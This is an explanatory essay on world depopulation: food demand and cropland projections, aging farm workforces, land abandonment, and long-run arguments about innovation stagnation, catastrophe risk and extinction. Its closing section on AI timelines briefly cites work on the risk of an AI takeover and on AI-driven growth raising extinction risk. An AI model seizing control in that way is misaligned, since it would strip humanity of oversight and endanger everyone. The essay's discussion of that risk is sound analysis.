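Richer diets explain only part of the remainder. Bodirsky and colleagues trace the growth in food demand per person to three causes of similar size: rising body weight, more household waste, and a taller population with a larger share of adults. Falling birth rates raise the share of adults, who eat more than young children. A country with fewer births can therefore need more food per person even if nobody changes their diet.

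### Food demand after the population peak

The same researchers' central scenario shows how food demand can outlast population growth. It uses the original "middle of the road" pathway, SSP2, in which population is lower in 2100 than in 2050. The next table converts their totals into daily calories per person, including food that households throw away. (An exajoule is about 240 trillion kilocalories.)

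| Year | Population (billions) | Food demand (exajoules) | Kilocalories per person per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 6.9 | 30 | 2,850 |
| 2050 | 9.2 | 45 | 3,200 |
| 2100 | 8.9 | 48 | 3,500 |

Between 2050 and 2100, population falls by 3%, but food demand per person rises by about 10%, so total demand rises by 7%.

Ausubel and colleagues suggest that obesity limits demand for calories to about 4,000 kilocalories per person a day. A rise from 3,500 to 4,000 would offset a population decline of 0.5% a year for only about 27 years. After that, demand for calories would fall with population, though people could still switch from grain to meat.

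Food demand in 2100 depends heavily on the population path. At 3,500 kilocalories per person per day, the 10.2 billion people in the UN's medium variant would need about 55 exajoules a year, and the 7.0 billion in its low variant about 37. The lower figure is well below the table's figure for demand in 2050 but still above demand in 2010.

Food demand will grow most where populations are young and incomes low. *Projected landscape-scale repercussions of global action for climate and biodiversity protection* projects that it will rise 35% worldwide between 2015 and 2050, but 123% in sub-Saharan Africa, 65% in the Middle East and North Africa, and 56% in India. In Africa, higher incomes add to the effect of population growth. The Food Security Portal, a website on food policy, reports that African demand still responds strongly to income, while in Europe and the Americas the response is weakening,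 possibly because people there already eat about as much as they want and are getting older.

China's share of the growth in food demand is already shrinking. OECD forecasters expect it to account for 13% of the increase in world consumption over the next decade, because its population is falling and most of its people are well fed. They expect sub-Saharan Africa's net imports of basic foods to rise by 55%. Falling demand in East Asia and Europe could leave more grain for African buyers, but they would need the income to pay for it.

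### Has farmland peaked?

In 2012, Ausubel announced that humanity had "reached peak farmland", according to Rockefeller University's *Changes in population growth, consumption and farming begin to return former farmlands*. The forecast behind this announcement splits cropland into five factors:

cropland = people × income per person × calories per unit of income × crops per calorie × land per unit of crops

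The yearly percentage changes in the factors add up to approximately the change in cropland.

| Factor | 1995–2010, % a year | Forecast for 2010–2060, % a year |
|---|---|---|
| People | +1.24 | +0.9 |
| Income per person | +1.53 | +1.8 |
| Food calories per unit of income | −1.35 | −1.6 |
| Crops grown per food calorie | +1.04 | +0.4 |
| Land per unit of crops | −2.42 | −1.7 |
| **Cropland** | **+0.04** | **−0.2** |

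The third factor falls because people spend little of any extra income on more calories. The fourth rises when farmers grow more feed or fuel. On these assumptions, cropland shrinks from 1,533 million hectares in 2009 to 1,385 million in 2060, which frees an area about two and a half times the size of France.

World cropland grew by 78 million hectares, or 5%, between 2001 and 2023, according to FAO's *Land statistics 2001–2023* (2025). Africa added 75 million hectares, while cropland shrank in North America and in eastern and southern Europe. Permanent pasture shrank by 150 million hectares worldwide, so total farmland fell by 2%. Ausubel's forecast was about cropland, so it was wrong, at least on the timing, even though total farmland shrank.

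Part of the error comes from population, which grew by about 1.1% a year between 2010 and 2024, faster than the assumed 50-year average of 0.9%. In the UN's medium variant, population growth slows to an average of about 0.55% a year from 2024 to 2060. If the other factors kept changing at their recent pace, this slowdown alone would turn cropland growth of 0.2% a year into a decline of about 0.3% a year.

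The ten-model study by Gibson and colleagues gives a less optimistic projection. On current trends, cropland keeps growing by 0.28% a year to 2050, and total farmland ends up 6% larger than in 2020. Cropland could peak before mid-century, but in most of the models this would require faster growth in yields or a change in diets.

### Cropland with more or fewer people

Land-use models give very different results for 2100. The next table shows how crop demand and farmland change from 2005 in Popp and colleagues' scenarios without new climate policies. In 2005, the world produced 3,750 million tonnes of crops (dry matter), and farmland covered 4,900 million hectares.

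| Scenario | Population | Change in crop demand (million tonnes) | Change in farmland |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSP1, sustainability | Low | +1,983 | −810 million hectares |
| SSP5, fossil-fuelled growth | Low | +2,870 | Cropland grows until 2050, then shrinks; pasture shrinks throughout |
| SSP2, middle of the road | Medium | +2,860 | +435 million hectares, excluding energy crops |
| SSP3, regional rivalry | High | +4,384 | +1,080 million hectares |

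Food demand depends on diet and waste as well as population. SSP5 has a low population, but its people eat more meat and waste more food than those in SSP1, so it needs as many crops as SSP2. In SSP3, the population is large and crop yields improve slowly, so farmland expands into forests.

Clearing or abandoning land also affects the climate. Between 2005 and 2100, land-use change releases 402 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in SSP3. In SSP1, plants regrowing on former farmland absorb 54 billion tonnes more than land clearing releases. The difference between the two scenarios would change warming by roughly 0.2°C, but population causes only part of that difference.

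*Key determinants of global land-use projections* (Stehfest, van Zeist and colleagues, 2019) changes one group of assumptions at a time in six models to separate their effects on land use. Population and farm productivity have the most influence on cropland. On average, the models imply that 10% more people require at least 5% more cropland. Cropland grows proportionally less than population partly because extra demand raises food prices, so each person eats a little less and farmers try harder to raise yields. When population falls, lower prices have the opposite effects, which offset some of the land savings.

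If cropland changes by half as much as population in percentage terms, the UN's low variant, with 9% fewer people than the medium variant in the early 2050s, would need about 5% less cropland. The true reduction would be smaller, since most of the missing people would have been children or young adults. By 2100, the low variant has 31% fewer people and would need about 16% less cropland, or roughly 250 million hectares at today's total. The birth rate therefore has little effect on how much land farmers need by mid-century but a large effect by 2100.

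### Meat, biofuels, yields and climate

Changes in diet could affect land use much sooner than changes in birth rates. In 2007, farmers grew cereals and oilseeds containing nearly 5,000 kilocalories per person per day, but the food supply from all sources was only 2,798. Ausubel and colleagues estimate that about half the calories in these crops never reached people as food. Much of that half went to animals, which consume more calories than they provide as meat, milk and eggs.

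Gibson and colleagues also simulate a world that adopts a healthy diet with little red meat, halves food waste and raises farm productivity faster. Farm output in 2050 is then 17% lower than on current trends, and farmland shrinks by 6% from its 2020 area instead of growing by 6%. A fall in births could not achieve as much by 2050. But the modellers assume that people change their tastes willingly and at no cost, and OECD forecasters see little sign of a lasting shift away from meat in rich countries.

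Biofuels were the main surprise for earlier forecasters. The land used for fuel crops grew from less than 4 million hectares in 1995 to nearly 25 million in 2007, more than the entire increase in the world's arable land between 1995 and 2010. Biofuel use is now growing by about 1.3% a year, but ambitious climate policy could increase it far more. In Popp and colleagues' scenarios with the deepest emission cuts, energy crops occupy between 270 million and 1,517 million hectares in 2100. The upper figure is almost as large as all of today's cropland, and it depends much more on climate policy than on population size.

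Higher yields will probably remain the main source of extra food. The OECD-FAO forecasters attribute 73% of crop growth over the next decade to higher yields and another 9% to more intensive use of existing land, such as growing more than one crop a year. They expect yields in rich countries to grow by no more than 0.5% a year for most products, because farmers there already use the best methods. Poorer countries have more room to improve. In Ausubel and colleagues' forecast, cutting the land needed per unit of crops by 2.1% a year instead of 1.7% would spare another 252 million hectares by 2060, while slowing population growth from 0.9% to 0.7% a year would spare 132 million.

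Climate change makes these gains less certain. Van Dijk's *Systematic literature review and meta-analysis of global food security projections* puts the increase in food demand by 2050 at 30% to 62% when climate change is included, a slightly wider range than without it. The worst case for the number of people at risk of hunger changes more, from an 8% rise to a 30% rise. The land-use scenarios in the table above leave out the effects of warming on harvests, so farmers may need more land than the table shows.

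Sudden shortages can matter more than any of these trends. After conflict in the Middle East disrupted trade through the Strait of Hormuz in 2026, the OECD and FAO modelled a severe case in which fertilizer costs 29% more than expected that year. In this case, cereal output falls by 2.3% in low-income countries and by less than 1% in richer ones. A smaller world population would do little to protect against such a shock, because the poorest countries would still be unable to afford fertilizer and imports.

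### Fewer and older farmers

A smaller population has fewer people to feed but also fewer to work on farms. Farmers are already old in many countries with low birth rates. In Japan most are over 65, and in the European Union more than half of farm managers are 55 or older.

A smaller farm workforce need not reduce the food supply. In Gibson and colleagues' baseline, the number of farm workers falls by 28% between 2020 and 2050 while output rises by 38%. Output per worker would have to grow by about 2.2% a year, reaching 1.9 times its 2020 level. This estimate is rough because only three of the ten models include employment figures, but workers have been leaving farms for a long time without causing food shortages.

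Machines and larger farms allow fewer farmers to produce the same amount of food. Suppose 100 farmers each work 20 hectares and half of them retire without successors. If the others rent the empty fields and buy bigger machines, each works 40 hectares and total output can stay the same. This is easier on the plains of northern France than on small, steep rice terraces in Japan, where large machines cannot turn. Farmers are therefore likely to abandon the steepest and most remote fields first.

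According to the OECD, farm workers in high-income countries each produce just over $21,000 of output a year, compared with less than $1,000 in low-income countries. Much of this gap reflects farm size and how much equipment farmers can afford. In rich countries, young people who want to start farming often cannot get land or credit, and unstable incomes put others off. Countries could address these obstacles without raising the birth rate.

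Most workers who leave farming do so because other jobs pay better, and this happens in growing populations too. Low birth rates mean fewer people to take over farms, but farm employment would fall under any of the UN's population projections. In Africa, the greater danger is that machines replace farm workers before there are enough other jobs for them.

### Does nature recover on abandoned land?

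Farmland has shrunk along with population before. Gibson and colleagues estimate that population fell by 5% and farmland by 6% in the third century, and that population fell by 3% and farmland by 7% in the fourteenth, the century of the Black Death. Farmers can also abandon land while the world's population is growing, as it is today. Daskalova and Kamp (2023) report in *Abandoning land transforms biodiversity* that the share of people living in rural areas has fallen by about a quarter in less than 50 years, and that land abandonment is accelerating.

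Uchida, Matanle and Li (2025) note in *Biodiversity change under human depopulation in Japan* that habitats and species have been lost as populations and economies have grown. But depopulation doesn't automatically bring them back. In Japan's warm, wet climate, grassland survives only where people keep managing it. Many grassland species live in meadows and on the banks between rice paddies. In *Hard come, easy go*, Fukasawa and Ishihama (2026) find that this habitat has deteriorated rapidly around abandoned villages.

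Abandoning farmland harms species that need open, managed land, but it can benefit those that need forest or wetland. In a thesis at Hokkaido University, the ecologist Munehiro Kitazawa concludes that abandoned farmland can provide valuable habitat for species that lost their original homes when farming expanded, and he gives the highest priority to conserving forest and wetland species. Paying people to mow a few of the richest meadows would protect some of the open-land species while the rest of the land grows wild.

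The recovery of abandoned farmland may also not last. After the Soviet Union broke up, cattle production collapsed and farmers abandoned 30 to 60 million hectares. The regrowing plants and soils took up large amounts of carbon, but farmers later ploughed the land again and reversed the gain. If the world's population shrinks for generations, farmers will have less reason to return to such land, unless demand for meat or energy crops offsets the decline.

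## Arguments about humanity's long-run prospects

Writers on the far future worry less about the first century of population decline than about what follows. Some argue that a much smaller population might not survive a disaster. Others argue that innovation would nearly stop, leaving people to live with dangerous technology for longer. A few extrapolate low birth rates to extinction, but low birth rates alone are unlikely to end humanity because they would have to last nearly a thousand years or more. The arguments about stagnation are stronger, but they depend on whether AI takes over research before innovation slows.

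### Ordinary birth rates and a later disaster

Geruso and Spears, in *With a Whimper*, a 2023 working paper, address longtermists, who give great weight to future generations because there could be so many of them. The philosopher William MacAskill illustrates the idea in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) by supposing that ten billion people live on Earth for 500 million years. Geruso and Spears point out that this leaves open who would have all those babies. Their own argument has three premises:

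1. Fertility rates that are ordinary today spread to the whole world and last for centuries.
2. The population becomes so small that a disaster could end humanity or rule out a good future.
3. Nothing corrects the decline before then.

They present this as a risk, not a prediction.

The second premise is the hardest to make precise, because nobody has established how small a population must be to become vulnerable. Geruso and Spears use ten million births a year as a marker, about 7% of today's number, and call it arbitrary. Births were last that low around 800 BCE, but people now live much longer. If everyone lives to 100, ten million births a year sustain a population of one billion. A population that is still shrinking when births reach that level would be even larger, because its older generations are larger.

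*With a Whimper* is the source for the years when births pass the marker in the next table. The last two columns are rough calculations based on each rate of decline continuing.

| Long-run children per woman | Births fall below 10 million a year | World population then | Population falls to 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 2660 | 1.2 billion | About 3800 |
| 1.66 | 2445 | 1.4 billion | About 3150 |
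| 1.5 | 2345 | 1.7 billion | About 2850 |
| 1.2 | 2280 | 2.7 billion | About 2600 |

A world of one to three billion people is not obviously fragile. It would have at least as many people as the world had in 1800, with far better technology.

Geruso and Spears's main example of a small population's vulnerability is an asteroid that will kill everyone unless people pay to deflect it. Deflecting it costs the same however many people are alive. If incomes are equal, a 0.1% tax on ten billion people raises more than a 50% tax on ten million. But a billion people could raise as much as the ten billion with a tax of 1%. The argument therefore applies mainly to populations of millions, which are about a thousand years away if fertility settles at 1.66.

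Natural disasters on that scale are also very rare. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) cites an estimate that natural causes have less than a one in 870,000 chance of ending humanity in any year, or about 0.1% over a thousand years. Man-made dangers are more worrying, but Geruso and Spears leave out how population size affects them. A larger population might develop more vaccines as well as more weapons.

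A smaller population would have fewer specialists too. Geruso and Spears doubt that anyone can know whether a much smaller economy would have produced mRNA vaccines. This is a reasonable worry about living standards and resilience, but losing some advanced medicine is far less serious than extinction. A summary of *Depopulation and Longtermism*, the version published in 2025, describes a future with "only a few hundred million of us", whereas the working paper also allowed for a few million.

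### Would low fertility last that long?

The argument depends on low fertility lasting for many generations, but the evidence that it persists covers only a few decades. Geruso and Spears count 27 countries where completed fertility has fallen below 1.9 (another count gives 24), and it has not risen back above two in any of them. But even if each country were an independent case, zero recoveries out of 27 would be consistent with a chance of recovery as high as about 10%.

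Suppose the world has a 5% chance in each generation of a lasting return to replacement fertility. Low fertility then has a 54% chance of continuing for 12 generations, roughly the time from 2100 until births pass the marker at a fertility rate of 1.66. It has a 17% chance of continuing for the 35 generations until the population falls to ten million.

Geruso and Spears reply, much as Weil does, that no known force pulls fertility toward two children per woman. Couples can choose the size of their own family but not the average. This is a good argument against expecting an automatic balance, but a weaker one against the possibility that people will change how many children they want. Karpf, in *Defusing the Depopulation Bomb*, accuses them of dismissing that possibility in their later book. In the working paper, they accept that a new norm of larger families could spread, but think it imprudent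 to count on one.

High-fertility groups could also end the decline. In simulations that Geruso and Spears cite, such a group takes about seven centuries to have a major effect on world population. That would be soon enough to keep the population above ten million if fertility elsewhere were 1.66 children per woman, but not if it were 1.2.

### Hanson's innovation pause

Robin Hanson expects trouble much sooner, because he thinks the pace of innovation depends on the size of the world economy. In *Shrinking Economies Don't Innovate*, he argues that an economy half its peak size would produce at most half as many innovations a year as at its peak.

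In *How Much More Innovation Before Pause?*, he estimates how much innovation is left:

*T* = *D* × log<sub>2</sub>(1 + *H*/*D*)

where *D* is the time the economy takes to double while it grows, and *H* the time it takes to halve once it shrinks. *T* is the number of years of normal growth that would produce as much innovation as the whole decline. If *D* is 24 years and *H* is 60, *T* is 43 years. Hanson assumes that normal growth continues for 30 years before the decline, so about 73 years' worth of innovation remains.

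Halving times of 30 to 120 years give a range of 58 to 92 years' worth. Hanson matches the 120-year halving time to a fertility rate of 1.68, but with replacement at 2.1 and 30-year generations, a population with that rate halves in 93 years. This correction lowers the top of his range only from 92 to 85.

Hanson writes that innovation "grinds to a halt", but one of his readers objects that it would only slow down. Both are partly right, because people would keep finding new ideas but total knowledge would approach a limit, as in Jones's model.

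A bigger weakness is the assumption that the economy shrinks as fast as the population. If population fell by 1.15% a year while income per person grew by 1%, the economy would take about 460 years to halve, and the formula would give 134 years' worth of innovation. Income could not keep growing at that pace if innovation slowed, so the true figure would be lower, but it could still exceed the 100 years that Hanson treats as the upper limit.

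In *Turn the Ship, or Abandon It*, Hanson predicts several centuries of decline rather than extinction. He expects insular groups with large families to eventually bring back growth, but fears that they will discard many of today's values and inventions.

### Living longer with dangerous technology

MacAskill argues that a long period of stagnation is dangerous because people could get stuck with unsafe technology. If progress had stopped in the 1920s, for example, the world would have had no good replacement for fossil fuels. A 0.1% annual risk of catastrophe from existing technology would add up to about 10% over a century and 63% over a thousand years.

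Trammell and Aschenbrenner develop this idea in a mathematical model. They use the term "state risk" for danger that comes from technology people already have. Nuclear arsenals are a clear example, since they remain dangerous even if all weapons research stops. The probability that humanity never suffers such a catastrophe is

*S* = e<sup>−*X*</sup>

where *X* is the sum of the yearly risks over all future years. Faster progress lowers *X* by shortening the time spent at each level of technology. If technology stops advancing and the yearly risk stays constant, *X* grows without limit and a catastrophe eventually becomes certain.

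Progress can prevent this only if later technology is safer or people manage it better. Trammell and Aschenbrenner expect better management, because richer people are willing to give up more consumption for safety. In their main simulation, the yearly risk is about 0.1% today, rises for a few decades and then falls. The simulation gives humanity a 65% chance of avoiding catastrophe for good, and skipping ahead ten years raises that chance by about 0.7 percentage points.

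In the simulation, permanent survival requires much faster technological progress than a stable population would provide. If technology grows in proportion to time raised to the power *k*, permanent survival is possible only if *k* is greater than 5. A constant population gives a *k* of about one third in the worked example of Jones's model. Stabilization might delay a catastrophe, but only sustained rapid growth, perhaps from AI, could prevent one permanently.

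The philosopher David Thorstad criticized Aschenbrenner's original 2020 version for tying risk to consumption, according to a summary of *High risk, low reward*. Thorstad considers new technology a more likely source of the worst dangers. The 2024 version links risk to technology instead, but it still assumes that governments balance safety and consumption sensibly. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that bad enough policy could reverse their result.

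### When stagnation is safer

Stagnation could instead protect humanity if the main danger comes from inventing new technologies. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this transition risk.

Suppose that each doubling of technology carries a 5% risk of catastrophe, however long it takes. Ten doublings then carry a total risk of 40%. A shrinking population whose productivity never doubles, as in the example from Jones's model, would face a total risk below 5%. The risk is lower because people never make the dangerous inventions that further doublings would bring. Merely slowing down would delay those inventions without reducing the total risk.

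Faster growth can sometimes reduce transition risk as well. For example, monitoring wastewater for new diseases protects against several risky biology experiments at once, so it can be cheaper to run those experiments together than one after another. In a revised version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that if some risky technology already exists, the safest growth rate is typically above zero and may be high.

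Nobody has measured how much of the danger to humanity comes from existing technology and how much from future inventions, so the models cannot show whether stagnation caused by depopulation would raise or lower the total risk.

### Extrapolating to extinction

The demographers David Swanson and Jeff Tayman calculate in *Human Extinction* that humanity could die out by 2394. The number of children under five for each adult aged 15 to 44 fell by 7.5% between 2019 and 2024, and they assume that it keeps falling by the same percentage every five years. The next table applies the same decline to a fertility rate of 2.25 to show what this means for family size.

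| Year | Implied children per woman | Projected population |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 2.25 | 8.1 billion |
| 2074 | 1.03 | 7.6 billion |
| 2124 | 0.47 | 2.8 billion |
| 2174 | 0.22 | 363 million |
| 2224 | 0.10 | 17 million |
| 2274 | 0.05 | 273,000 |

By about 2100, the world's average fertility would be below South Korea's record low of 0.72 births per woman, and it would keep falling until births stopped around 2299. The population would halve about every 34 years between 2074 and 2124, but every 11 years between 2174 and 2224. If fertility were constant, the halving time would eventually become constant too. The date of 2394 therefore comes from extending a five-year trend, which included the pandemic, for 275 years.

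Constant low fertility would take centuries to cause extinction. At one child per woman, a population halves every 28 years and takes about 930 years to fall from ten billion to one person. *Declining fertility rates* (2023) quotes Hanson's estimates of 830 years at that rate and 1,660 years at 1.4 children per woman. His figures are reasonable for the slightly shorter generations he assumes. He considers extinction unlikely.

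Dougan (2026), in *Observations concerning the extinction of humanity and exocivilizations*, assumes that fertility settles at 1.35 children per woman. In his table, the population falls to ten million in 2549 and to 10,000, his threshold for extinction, in 3002. These dates imply that the population halves about every 45 years, close to the 47 years given by the standard formula. However, his text predicts a billion people in 2300 and about ten million in 2500, while his table implies about 440 million and 21 million.

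In Dougan's extreme case, fertility settles at 0.6 and the population falls to 10,000 by 2434. The arithmetic is again roughly right, but he describes 0.6 as South Korea's current rate, and the actual rate is higher.

Both papers treat humanity as a single group with one fertility rate. They leave out the growing share of people who would come from larger families, and they give little weight to changes in what people want as their communities lose people. Dougan mentions cloning and longer lives as possible remedies but assumes that people will reject artificial population growth on ethical grounds.

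Dougan also uses depopulation to explain why nobody has found signs of alien civilizations. Hanson's "Great Filter" is a hypothesized obstacle that stops life from spreading through the galaxy. Dougan suggests that intelligent species learn to control births, become comfortable and die out. This would explain the lack of signs only if almost every civilization failed in the same way, since a single exception might spread widely. Life may also be rare, so the lack of signs is weak evidence about future human birth rates.

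### Centuries of decline, decades of AI progress

Most forecasts of AI that could transform the economy span decades, not centuries. In *My AI Opinions*, the blogger Scott Alexander gives AI a 50% chance of being able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs by 2034, and a 75% chance by 2045. Even the later date is about ten years before the earliest forecast date for peak population, and more than two centuries before births could fall to ten million a year in Geruso and Spears's scenarios.

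AI could solve the problem of stagnation, but it could also create dangers that would arrive long before the population becomes small. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) considers how AI could bring a century of progress in a decade, along with new weapons and the risk of an AI takeover. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) finds that faster growth driven by AI raises the risk of extinction if people do nothing to reduce it.

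Hanson sees AI as a possible solution but doubts that it will reach human level before innovation stalls. That doubt now looks too strong, because AI already does some research with little human help and he estimates that at least 58 years' worth of innovation is still to come.

Sumner, in *Fertility and the AI event horizon*, argues that the AI boom makes the more distant future almost impossible to forecast. He considers three possibilities: AI progress slows dramatically, robots with human-level intelligence do almost all jobs, or superintelligence changes the world in unpredictable ways. Depopulation would matter most for innovation if AI progress slows dramatically.

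In The Free Press, the economist Tyler Cowen imagines shrinking countries with billions of AI agents. He expects human work to become more valuable, especially in jobs with physical tasks. On this view, people could remain scarce and important even when ideas are plentiful.

Geruso and Spears still think the danger deserves attention because AI might not arrive in time and "depopulation could win the race". Suppose there is a 10% chance that AI never takes over research, and a 50% chance that low fertility then lasts long enough to leave a small, stagnant population. The combined chance is 5%. The chance of extinction would be much lower, since a small population could survive for a very long time, but even a small risk matters when all future generations are at stake.

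People will know much more about AI by 2050, when the UN expects the population to still be growing. Waiting until then would mean a smaller population in the end, but it would not make recovery impossible. Geruso and Spears want researchers to start studying the causes of low fertility now. They do not propose a particular policy, and they warn that politicians could use fear of depopulation to justify coercion.
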